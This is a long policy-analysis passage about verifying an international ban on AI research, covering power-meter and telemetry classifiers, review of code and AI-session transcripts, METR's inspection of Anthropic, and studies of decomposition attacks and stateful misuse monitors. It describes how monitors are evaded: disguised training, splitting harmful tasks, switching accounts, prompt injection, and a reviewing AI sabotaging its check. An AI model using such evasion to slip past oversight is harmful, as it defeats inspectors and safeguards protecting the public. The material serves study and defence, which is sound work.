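*H* ≤ [(*a*ₘₐₓ − *a*ₘᵢₙ)*D* + (*O*ₘₐₓ − *O*ₘᵢₙ)] / *b*ₘᵢₙ

If the declared work could take 1.0 to 1.4 units of energy per operation, for example, the verifier can't rule out that up to 0.4 units per operation went to hidden work. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free on the chip.

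Kimpson and his coauthors measured these ranges on Nvidia's A100 chips. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity over the same period. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a faster number format than the declared work. This is a cautious upper bound, but they also found a schedule that hid at least 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The upper bound fell to 0.059 under the tightest restrictions they considered, which included letting the verifier rerun the declared work under the conditions it observed.

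If the same fraction held for a cluster of 1,000 H100s, the work that couldn't be ruled out would equal the output of 59 chips. At full speed, those chips could repeat all the experiments behind the transformer in about 11 minutes. A meter combined with reruns could therefore rule out a large secret training run on a known cluster, but not the small experiments that much research starts with. The reruns are also necessary because Kimpson and colleagues assume that the declared work took place, which a power reading can't confirm.

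Most work on verification has focused on larger uses of AI chips. Baker and colleagues, for example, study only uses of thousands of chips for several months. Checks designed for that scale are better suited to enforcing a cap on training than a ban on research.

### Telling training from inference

Power can also indicate what kind of computation a chip is doing, and workload classification looks for differences such as those between inference and training. Inference runs a finished model by sending data forward through the network. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training uses about three times as much energy for the same number of tokens. Training also updates the weights, and during this step the chip mostly moves data in and out of memory and draws noticeably less power.

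In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second. The readings don't expose a model's weights or data. The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU (graphics processing unit, the main kind of AI chip), ranging from a laptop GPU to the B200 used in data centers. Of these, 867 were training runs (about half of them disguised), 352 were inference runs, and 185 were other work, such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They then trained a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, to classify half-minute stretches of readings as training or not.

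The classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time on runs outside its training data. This figure pools all nine GPU models and includes disguised runs, but the training data contained other runs with the same disguises. The classifier correctly identified 98.9 percent of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other runs as training. When the researchers left any one GPU model out of the training data, accuracy on that model was still at least 99 percent. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent when an operator who knew how the classifier worked used a new disguise.

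With a false-positive rate of 3 percent, most alarms would be false if few jobs were mislabeled. Suppose operators declare 10,000 jobs as inference, and 20 of them are really training. If the classifier's error rates for half-minute stretches held for whole jobs, it would flag nearly all of those 20, along with about 300 honest jobs, so roughly 15 of every 16 alarms would be false. Inspectors could require stronger evidence before acting, but they would then miss more of the short training runs.

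Rahman and Tajdari assume that nobody can tamper with the readings. In a data center under inspection, the operator's own software reports the readings, so preventing tampering would require new hardware protections. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a sensor that an inspector could own. They clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models left out of its training data.

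They also tried four ways of disguising training, each of which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. They tested each disguise against a classifier trained on the other three. The classifier caught three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time, but the fourth only 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a check for the brief dip in power during a weight update raised detection of the fourth to at least 98 percent.

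Both classifiers need examples of the training they are supposed to find. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a monitor that learns only what the declared work looks like and flags anything else, so inspectors don't have to guess how an operator might hide training.

The test used 23.4 hours of current measurements from one H200 GPU. Every AI job ran the same small language model, with 168 million weights. The declared work was inference and idling. The monitor scored each five-second window by how much it differed from recordings of that work. Kimpson set the threshold so that 5 percent of windows in a separate set of declared recordings would exceed it. An alarm began when three out of five successive windows exceeded the threshold.

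The monitor flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained training, whether or not it was disguised. On a separate test day, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The remaining half hour of actual inference produced no false alarms, but that is too short to rule out a rate as high as 6.3 an hour. At the overall rate of one false alarm in 8.8 hours, a data center with a sensor on each of 1,000 chips would have more than 100 false alarms an hour.

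The monitor's accuracy depends on its reference recordings. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the monitor raised an alarm for nearly all the time the chip was idle, which inspectors would soon notice. A more dangerous failure is that an operator who trained during the recording could stop the monitor from detecting training, with no outward sign. Kimpson advises inspectors to witness the recordings and to test the monitor regularly with work they know is training. They should also record on several days, because in one check a monitor using references from a single day flagged 29 percent of the same kind of inference on other days.

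A single power meter for a whole facility would be easier to install and guard than thousands of probes. When many chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and the facility's power use rises and falls with them. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) describe a method that tracks this rhythm even as it drifts. In simulated data, it detected at least 96 percent of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Over a day, it detected at least 87 percent of the runs hidden by the strongest method they tried. In small-scale tests, runs hidden this way needed 93 to 267 percent more computation to reach the same result.

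The method detects a rhythm, so other loads with a similar cycle also trigger it. A more serious limitation for research control is that it treats smaller runs as background, which would include a prohibited experiment of modest size. In the simulation, one dominant job takes 90 percent of the peak power, and eight smaller training and fine-tuning runs share the rest, whether the dominant job is training or inference.

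Traffic between machines gives a similar result. Machines that train one model together must constantly exchange updates, while machines that serve separate copies of a finished model exchange little. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured an average of about 1 gigabyte per second for training, 100,000 times the 10 kilobytes per second for inference. They propose a limit of 1 megabyte per second, which would allow ordinary inference but make training across machines impractically slow. Their test involved only two machines with two chips each, and the measurement software ran on the operator's own hardware, where the operator could easily falsify its readings. The limit would also have no effect on training that fits inside one machine, as the transformer experiments did.

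### Permitted and prohibited training look alike

Suppose the company had declared the insurance job as customer service. Eight H100s at full speed would take about 40 minutes to finish it, which is roughly 500 of Kimpson's five-second windows. If the method works as well on larger models, an inspector would have ample evidence that the label was false.

But the job was fine-tuning, as the company declared. Whatever the company's purpose, a rerun would reproduce the weights, the sensors would indicate training, and the energy use would fit the declared number of operations.

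Kimpson's monitor would have another problem under an agreement that allows some training. In one test, full fine-tuning made up 7 percent of the reference recordings used to teach the monitor what was normal, and the monitor then flagged no part of a separate fine-tuning run. Kimpson ran this test to see what would happen if an operator corrupted the reference. But small training runs are lawful under the draft agreement, so even an operator who recorded the reference honestly would include fine-tuning, and the monitor would learn to accept it. A separate signature for each declared program might expose a job that ran a different program, but it would not expose the insurance job, which ran the program it declared.

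Baker and colleagues would check whether declared work is allowed by verifying that the models, data and code have the properties the agreement requires. This is feasible for a rule that a test can settle, such as a cap on operations or a maximum score on a test of hazardous abilities. A ban on research that would greatly improve general-purpose training provides no such test. Cankaya similarly says that software can reliably check whether a model is on an approved list, but that deciding whether its outputs are evidence of a forbidden use takes judgment. The draft would have AI inspectors read the material inside the sealed facility, a kind of check that a meter can't do.

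Reinforcement learning makes even training and inference hard to tell apart, because it involves both. The model's attempts at a task are inference, and it then trains on some of them. If a forward pass counts as one unit of computation, each attempt takes one unit to produce and three more to train on. If the model makes eight attempts and trains on all of them, inference is a quarter of the computation. If it trains on only one, inference is 8 units out of 11, or 73 percent. Inference's share of chip time is probably even higher, because producing text one token at a time leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused.

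Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their traffic limit may not work against reinforcement learning and leave the question to later research. Neither Gargiulo and Kulp nor Kimpson recorded any reinforcement learning, so their detection rates may not apply to it. This gap is considerable because OpenAI relied mostly on reinforcement learning when it trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible, and developers use it widely to improve their models. If one group of chips generates the model's attempts at a task and another updates the weights, sensors on the first group will record only inference, and "inference" will be an accurate label for those jobs.

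A research session with an AI agent consists entirely of inference, so a classifier that labels it inference is correct. To distinguish it from a session in which an agent helps a customer, an inspector would have to know what instructions the agent received and what it wrote.

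## Can reading code, prompts and outputs show what a job is for?

Inspectors could also read a job's code, its data and the text of any AI sessions. Scher's catalog lists 28 mechanisms for verifying restrictions on AI research, several of which rely on reading such content. He groups them by target: covert projects, organizations that have declared themselves, declared chips, and the spread of dangerous models and methods. For covert projects, he puts the most trust in whistleblowers and intelligence services. For declared organizations, he favors software that reads code and AI sessions and passes a case to a human only when needed. His rankings are informal, and he describes the catalog as early work.

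### What the reviewers would read

Four of the mechanisms involve reading a job's content. In the table, an organization is high-risk if its lawful work resembles prohibited research or if it has the skills and resources to do such research.

| Mechanism | What the reviewer reads | What counts as a hit | What reaches a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted code review | All production and research code at high-risk organizations, perhaps also experiment logs and research documents | Code that carries out prohibited research | Possibly only the finding, without the code |
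| Classifiers on AI sessions | Prompts, tool use and outputs | Use of a model for prohibited research | Cases that the software escalates |
| Review of training code | All code for training on monitored clusters, or only for runs above a set size | A new method that matters for frontier AI | Possibly only the result of an automated check |
| Review of training data | The data that went into a model | Data that breaks a rule, such as a limit on AI-generated text | Not specified |

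An inspector could learn much more about the insurance job from its code than from a power meter. An AI that read the training program would find the unusual weighting rule and could search the literature for it. If the rule was new and general, the AI might report that the code "implements a novel training algorithm", which is Scher's example of a finding. But the report would be equally true if the company cared only about insurance claims. Code review can identify the method a job uses, which may be enough under an agreement that restricts methods, but it is much less useful where permission depends on the job's purpose.

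Scher sees two difficulties with code review. Outside inspectors must be able to confirm that the right review happens every time, and the reviewing AI must be skilled, hard to trick and not trying to sabotage the check. An attested log could help with the first. Each entry already contains the hash of the program that ran, so the reviewing software could sign its verdict along with that hash, and inspectors could look for jobs without a verdict. The second is harder. Companies already use AI tools to find bugs and security flaws, and Scher thinks developers could adapt some of them. But these tools look for ways a program can do something its author didn't intend, and a program for prohibited research may work as intended.

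The review of training code targets groups that invent a method on a small hidden cluster and then need a large one to exploit it. Inspectors would probably know about most large clusters. They would check that every algorithm in a training run there was either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. The review is more promising if, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the most valuable inventions are useful mainly at large scale. Scher acknowledges that the review can't prevent a group from using a new method in a secret data center.

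To recognize a new method, the reviewer needs a list of the methods that existed before the agreement. Published papers would not be enough to compile it, because companies keep some methods secret, and a company still using an old unpublished technique would appear to have invented it after the agreement. Adding the secret methods would fix this, but the list would then contain the trade secrets of every company under inspection.

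To review training data, inspectors first establish that the data in the record was used to train the model. Scher cites some methods for this, but they need more research. Inspectors then check the data against the rules, which might limit the share of AI-generated text, the models allowed to generate that text, or the subjects the data covers. Scher expects improvements in data to be hard to define and to detect. The 60,000 insurance claims would probably comply with any such rule, since the novelty was in the training method.

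Transcripts of AI sessions may be the most revealing records. An agent usually has to know what an experiment is for to design it well, so its instructions often include the aim. Many AI companies already run classifiers on prompts and outputs to catch other forbidden uses, and Scher thinks extending them to AI research would be fairly easy. Proving to outside inspectors that the classifiers cover every session would be much harder. Users or models might also disguise the work. Because running a finished model takes few chips, inspectors could be confident only if nearly every relevant cluster had the classifiers.

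### Registering research plans in advance

All four kinds of review would be easier if the reviewer knew what the researchers intended to do. Under pre-registration, a high-risk organization files its research plan before work begins with the authorities, who decide whether a restriction applies. Scher cites reviews of clinical trials and human-subjects research as precedents. Those reviews are slow, but he thinks automation could make pre-registration much faster. He expects pre-registration mainly to prevent accidental violations.

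A plan also gives inspectors something to compare with the log. Suppose the insurance company files a plan to fine-tune its model on claims and release it if accuracy exceeds 85 percent. The model reaches 86 percent, but instead of releasing it, the company trains a second copy without the weighting rule, then tries the rule on a much larger model with mathematics problems. Each run could be ordinary product work, but the later ones don't fit the plan. That mismatch is evidence of intent, and the company would find it hard to argue that it had been studying insurance all along.

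The strength of that evidence depends on how often honest researchers depart from their plans. By Bayes' rule,

odds after a mismatch = odds before × (*m*ₚ / *m*ₗ),

where *m*ₚ is the share of prohibited projects that depart from their plans without filing an amendment, and *m*ₗ is the same share for lawful projects. Suppose one project in 500 is prohibited, *m*ₚ is 80 percent and *m*ₗ is 20 percent. A mismatch then raises the probability that a project is prohibited from 0.2 percent to about 0.8 percent. If amendments were so quick to file that *m*ₗ fell to 2 percent, the probability would be about 7 percent. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a mismatch would usually justify asking for more records and would rarely prove a violation by itself. Vague plans would weaken the evidence further, because almost any later job would fit them.

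A more basic problem is that the authorities must classify the plan before anyone knows the results, which are hard to predict. The insurance plan would probably win approval because nobody would expect a rule tested on claims to improve reasoning. If the rule did improve reasoning, the company would still have kept to its plan and its promise. Scher also suggests that authorities review papers before publication, when they could judge the actual results. But a laboratory that wanted to keep a useful method to itself would have no paper to submit.

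### How well can reviewers recognize AI research?

To test content review directly, researchers would give reviewers the code and transcripts of real projects, some forbidden under a written rule and some allowed, and count how many forbidden projects the reviewers missed and how many allowed ones they flagged. Scher reports no such test for any mechanism in his catalog, so evidence has to come from related tasks.

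Anthropic tested its own automated code review tool on past changes to its code. Reviewing every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. The tool might catch a larger share of ordinary bugs, because the ones in this test had escaped the checks in use at the time, but presumably nobody had tried to hide the bugs in the test.

People could not read everything to make up for the misses. By May 2026, Anthropic's models were writing more than 80 percent of the code that the company added to its codebase. In the second quarter, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and human review had become a bottleneck. Outside inspectors, who know the code less well, would depend even more on software to review it.

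Anthropic has also used its models to classify its own research. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced measures of how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computation. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the first measure. The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator rated how automated they were. By this measure, Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

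The exercise suggests that software can organize a laboratory's research records in considerable detail. But every task in the sample was AI development that the company had no reason to disguise, and the evaluator rated who did the work, not what it was for. A reviewer working for an inspector would have to separate AI research from other work in records that might be misleading.

Figures on oversight suggest that a human would read very little. According to IT之家, one system checks agents' actions before they happen, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another system examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. A person sees only the 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000 of those flagged. This may be sensible when the software is used to find dangerous actions, since the worst cases should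 stand out. But a session of prohibited research might contain no dangerous action, only competent experimental work, and a person would see it only if the software had learned to rank such work highly.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a scheme closer to what an agreement would need. Companies would log all their computation and attach the code and datasets to each research job. They would also keep transcripts of AI sessions, except those of customers whose data the provider isn't allowed to retain. AI and human reviewers would then sort the workloads into those that improve AI capabilities and those that don't, and an outside auditor would check the result. Work that helps both safety and capabilities would count as capabilities work. Dean and Larsen admit that this distinction is hard to define and has many edge cases.

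Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. They reached this figure by reasoning, without a trial. If it refers to a company's total computation, a developer with 100,000 H100s could have 6,000 of them in the wrong category, enough to run 750 experiments at once on eight chips each. That might be tolerable for their purpose, which is to slow AI development by moving most computation to other uses. But it would be a large gap in a ban on research, because eight H100s or fewer would have been enough for about half of the inventions in Barnett's study.

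The proposed sampling rule also favors large projects. Each company would publish descriptions of, for example, 30 projects that it had classed as unrelated to capabilities, drawn at random in proportion to the computation they used. If the draws are independent, a project that used a tenth of the total computation in this class has a 96 percent chance of appearing at least once, while one that used a thousandth has a 3 percent chance.

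### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In 2026 METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carried out something like an inspection of Anthropic. It had the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees inside the company from mid-August to late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and the use of AI. The work took roughly 27 person-weeks for one company, which was cooperating.

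METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or three times as fast would not have been surprising. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. The range of speed estimates is wide, even though the investigators had access to internal data and the researchers. METR was not assessing whether any particular job was permitted, but deciding what a disguised project was for could require at least as much judgment.

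Seeing private documents did make a difference. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI had sped up the company's research significantly, but less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less certain, putting the central estimate just below twofold and calling a higher figure plausible. METR, which had access to the private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

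A company's own summary can be weak evidence, as an earlier case shows. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February edition of the risk report, which relied partly on a staff survey about whether the model could automate research. METR judged the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It still agreed that the risk was very low, but on the basis of other evidence.

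METR's November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR was free to share its main conclusions and to report where redactions mattered. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress would be particularly relevant to an agreement that restricts better training methods.

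METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computation between capabilities and safety, a small version of the sorting that Dean and Larsen propose. Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. In its September post on measurements, Anthropic had published its own breakdown for one week in July. It had also announced a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organizations, who would monitor measures like these with access similar to that of its internal risk teams.

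Anthropic could set these terms because the arrangement was voluntary. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, says public evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. Treaty inspectors would need a legal right to see the records and to finish a check even if the company wanted to stop it.

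### Trade secrets and surveillance

Anthropic explained the redactions by saying that the information could help other developers move faster. This is a serious objection to content review in general, because the code that would reveal a prohibited training method is also the code a competitor would most want. An agreement between the United States and China would expose that code to inspectors from a rival state. Scher also warns that governments could misuse some of his mechanisms for political repression, suppression of legitimate research or excessive surveillance.

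He replies to the concern about trade secrets that an automated reviewer could report only what bears on compliance. The code would stay with the company, and inspectors would receive a short finding. If the review ran in a sealed facility like the one Cankaya describes, neither side would have to trust the other's machines.

This could work well for jobs that pass, since "no violation found" discloses little, although the reviewer would still have to compare the code with that sensitive list of older methods. Finding a violation reveals more. Reporting that a program contains a new training algorithm tells a rival that the company has one and roughly when it began testing it. Reporting only "fail" would disclose less, but the company could hardly contest the result without knowing the reason, and other governments would have no grounds for believing it.

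False positives would expose honest companies as well. If an AI reviewer screened 100,000 jobs a year and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the permitted ones, someone would have to clear about 1,000 jobs, and in disputed cases that would probably mean a person reading the code. A second automated review could reduce that number but might also dismiss some correct findings. The promise that only findings leave the building therefore depends on a false-positive rate that nobody appears to have measured for this task.

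In METR's case, releasing conclusions without the evidence protected Anthropic's secrets, but readers had to rely on METR's judgment. In late November, a committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions. In a reply dated December 4, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to provide the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Mowshowitz (2026) proposes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Congress subpoena the company instead.

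A state that ran its own AI reviewer in a sealed facility would be in a stronger position than the committee, because it would not have to trust an evaluator's report. It would still have to trust the reviewer's judgment, for example that a training method is irrelevant to frontier AI. Both sides can check whether a program matches a hash by repeating the calculation, but a second AI model that reaches the same judgment as the first may be making the same mistake.

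Limiting what the reviewer reports does less to answer the worry about surveillance. A classifier that runs on all AI sessions also reads requests from people with no connection to AI research. Scher notes that monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and ethical objections than monitoring human researchers, but an agent's transcript usually contains a person's instructions. With a different prompt, software that reports whether a session concerns prohibited research could report whether it concerns a protest, and restricting it to short answers would not prevent this. The two sides could agree on the classifier's instructions in advance and record a hash of them in the log, so that inspectors would notice any change. It is less certain that a foreign inspector would object on behalf of another state's citizens.

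## What do studies of split-up AI misuse show?

Companies that offer AI models to the public already have to look for harmful projects split into harmless-looking parts. Most models refuse a request to break into a company's network. But if a user splits the task into small technical requests, each one may look like ordinary engineering, and a safeguard that checks them separately can let them all through. Researchers call this a decomposition attack. It resembles submitting a prohibited research project as a series of permitted jobs, and experiments have tested ways to detect such attacks.

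The main defense is a stateful monitor, which evaluates a request together with earlier ones. Some monitors use only the current conversation, while others use a user's whole history or the traffic of all users. Inspectors with the log of a whole data center could likewise compare jobs across all accounts.

### Monitoring one conversation

The first studies used models that are now well out of date, so their figures are mainly of historical interest. Early in 2025, *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm* reported tests on 50 harmful tasks for AI agents, including fraud and disinformation. Splitting the tasks into parts cut the refusal rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 50 to 10 percent. Other language models acting as monitors read the parts together and told harmful intentions from harmless ones with up to 86 percent accuracy. Their accuracy fell sharply when the sequence also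 contained unrelated harmless tasks, and more capable models were not reliably better at monitoring.

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, a later paper presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, reached a more optimistic conclusion. It introduced DecomposedHarm, a dataset of 4,634 tasks for agents, image generators and question-answering models. Each task has a version split into harmless-looking parts. The paper's monitor is a small language model with a carefully written prompt, and it judges the whole sequence so far after each new part. It had a defense success rate of 93 percent, better than the larger models in the comparison, while cutting costs by 90 percent and delay by half. Adding unrelated tasks weakened it only slightly. The paper calls the problem "surprisingly easy", though its tests also date from the GPT-4o era.

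That success rate depends on how the dataset defines success. DecomposedHarm marks the part at which the harmful goal becomes achievable, and an alarm at or before that part counts as a success. A monitor that raised the alarm at a harmless first step would get full credit. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) therefore also measured when the alarm came.

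The researchers took 582 harmful and 583 harmless agent tasks from DecomposedHarm. A newer model, Google's Gemma 4, played the agent and simulated its tools. A typical harmful task has seven parts. In each transcript, the researchers marked a window that starts when the agent first commits to something harmful and ends when it carries out the overall goal. In one example, the agent commits to sending a phishing email in message 25 and mails out the stolen data in message 68. A first alarm is timely only if it falls between those two messages. The table gives results for four monitors that also ran on Gemma 4, each allowed to flag at most 10 percent of the harmless transcripts.

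| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Harmful tasks flagged | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message | The agent's action | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| Everything so far | The intent of the tasks taken together | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| Everything so far | The agent's latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Quotations that a model extracts from everything so far | The quoted evidence | 93.2% | 49.5% |

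Giving the monitor memory raises the share of harmful tasks it flags from 78 percent to about 95. The monitor does well even without memory, apparently because most of these tasks contain at least one step that looks suspicious on its own, such as sending a phishing email. The insurance job contains no such step, and neither would most small experiments, so a monitor of research jobs would flag a much smaller share of prohibited work without memory.

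Nearly all the badly timed alarms came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no direct harm. On an AI service, an early alarm interrupts someone who has not yet done anything wrong. An inspector might welcome it as a reason to look more closely, but it would be weak evidence of a violation, because almost every research job is preparation for the next one.

Pramod and colleagues also tested monitors on copies of harmful transcripts, changed so that the agent refuses at the point where it would first have done something harmful. Monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28 to 48 percent of these copies on most of the models tested. An inspector's monitor with the same weakness could flag a laboratory whose engineers had considered a prohibited experiment and rejected it.

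The other weakness is that a monitor's accuracy can depend on the type of misuse. In a prompt injection attack, an instruction hidden in an email or web page takes control of the agent. When prompted to judge the intent of the tasks, the monitor scored a randomly chosen harmful transcript above a harmless one 96 percent of the time for split-up tasks, but only 52 percent of the time for prompt injection, about the same as guessing. When prompted to judge the agent's actions, it did so 95 percent of the time for split-up tasks and 98.5 percent for prompt injection. A monitor that works on cyberattacks may therefore fail on AI research, and only testing it on AI research would show whether it does.

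These transcripts are synthetic, and language models placed most of the labels that mark where harm begins. When two different models labeled the same 40 transcripts, they chose the same message in 67.5 percent of cases. Pramod and colleagues also caution that a good score does not show how a monitor would perform against someone trying to deceive it, which is the case an inspector has to plan for.

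### Connecting requests from different accounts

A monitor that keeps only the current conversation loses a user's earlier requests when the user opens a new one. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested monitors that track a user across conversations. The researchers wrote biology and cybersecurity questions that weak models could not answer and well-guarded models refused, then generated sets of harmless-looking questions from them. If a monitor keeps only a user's latest requests, ordinary requests soon push out the important ones. The researchers' monitor instead kept up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from a history of as many as 400, and a language model judged them together.

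Judging the requests together raised the chance of ranking a harmful case above a harmless one from 71 to 86 percent with Llama-3-70B, the larger of two models. With a smaller model that the researchers had trained for the task, the chance rose only from 76 to 79 percent. Both models are now old. The method still produced many more false alarms when a user's history contained many innocent requests, and it assumes that the company can trace every request to a single user.

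Some of the same researchers dropped that assumption a year later. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that groups activity by its content, whichever account it comes from. It works in four steps:

1. An ordinary monitor reads the current conversation and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model turns the conversation into a list of numbers, *e*, so that conversations about similar things get similar lists.
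3. The system compares *e* with the center *c*ⱼ of each existing cluster of conversations and picks the cluster for which the product *e* · *c*ⱼ is largest. If even that product is below a set limit, the conversation starts a new cluster.
4. If the conversation is fairly suspicious by itself, or if the highest scores in its cluster add up to more than a threshold, a language model reads the most suspicious conversations in the cluster together and decides whether to block the request.

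Several moderately suspicious conversations can together trigger a review that none would have triggered alone. The resource-intensive last step rarely runs, so about 99 percent of traffic passes with almost no extra delay.

The monitor was tested on 50 cyberattack tasks hidden among harmless conversations with coding agents and chatbots. An attack counted as caught if the monitor blocked any part of it.

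| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | With clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | With clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Clustering caught more attacks than the ordinary monitor, and caught them roughly 30 percent earlier, with about the same burden on honest users. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, it could catch 85 percent of attacks while blocking 4.3 percent of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor had to block 9 percent to catch as many. But both monitors did worse as harmless traffic grew, and Brown and colleagues say the advantage of clustering narrows when background traffic is very large. A large data center would probably run far more than 100 lawful jobs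 for each prohibited one.

Six testers who knew exactly how the monitor worked then spent two months trying to get past it. They exposed weaknesses that the researchers tried to fix. Unexpectedly, they also tended to reuse variants of an approach after switching accounts, which gave the monitor several similar examples to compare. A laboratory that repeats an experiment with small changes would leave similar traces, although ordinary product teams also repeat experiments this way. Brown and colleagues conclude that their monitor helps catch distributed misuse but does not solve the problem.

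Clustering by subject works poorly when the parts of a project have little in common. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tried to solve this by training an embedding model to place parts of the same harmful goal close together even when their subjects differ. This training can also group requests from unrelated people with similar interests, so a second, unmodified model checks the first. The researchers assembled 3.62 million requests, including the parts of about 8,600 harmful goals, and tested the system on goals it had not seen in training. TwinGate detected more than 76 percent of the harmful goals and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2 percent of harmless requests, without any information about who had sent each request.

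A second paper by Sun, *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), suggests that this result depended on which harmless requests were in the test. It proves that when a service cannot tie requests to one actor, and honest users ask for the same things in the same way, stronger protection means more false blocks. The paper also tests existing defenses on 91 tasks, alongside 11,393 honest requests for the same pieces of software that the attacks needed. Each defense was allowed to block at most 1 percent of these honest requests and 0.5 percent of unrelated traffic. Within those limits, TwinGate and a version of the clustering monitor stopped no attacks.

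Most of the monitoring methods that Sun and colleagues tested were good at telling requests for the relevant software from unrelated traffic, so misunderstanding the requests does not fully explain why the monitors failed. They could not tell who would combine the answers, because the requests did not contain that information. The code for the insurance job likewise does not contain the job's purpose.

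### What AI companies have detected

Experiments like these use invented attacks, but Anthropic has described several real cases in which the evidence became clear only when its investigators compared many requests or accounts.

The best-known case is from September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a group the company believes worked for the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 organizations, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Each task looked legitimate on its own, but the sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect the operation. Investigators then spent ten days mapping it, banning accounts as they identified them. The company has since been working on ways to detect such operations earlier.

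Anthropic's reports on distillation are closer to the subject of AI research. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often do this lawfully with their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors to do it with Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic says three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, an average of fewer than 700 per account. A typical prompt might ask Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which is harmless by itself. Anthropic saw a pattern when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

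The company connected the accounts using internet addresses, technical information attached to the requests, and in some cases reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. In the DeepSeek campaign, accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests with coordinated timing. To confirm that MiniMax was behind another campaign, investigators compared the campaign's timing with the lab's public product plans, much as Scher suggests comparing a developer's records with its releases. They detected that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

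Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a later, larger case, attributing more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. The exchanges peaked at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organization and act against all of them together instead of banning them one by one.

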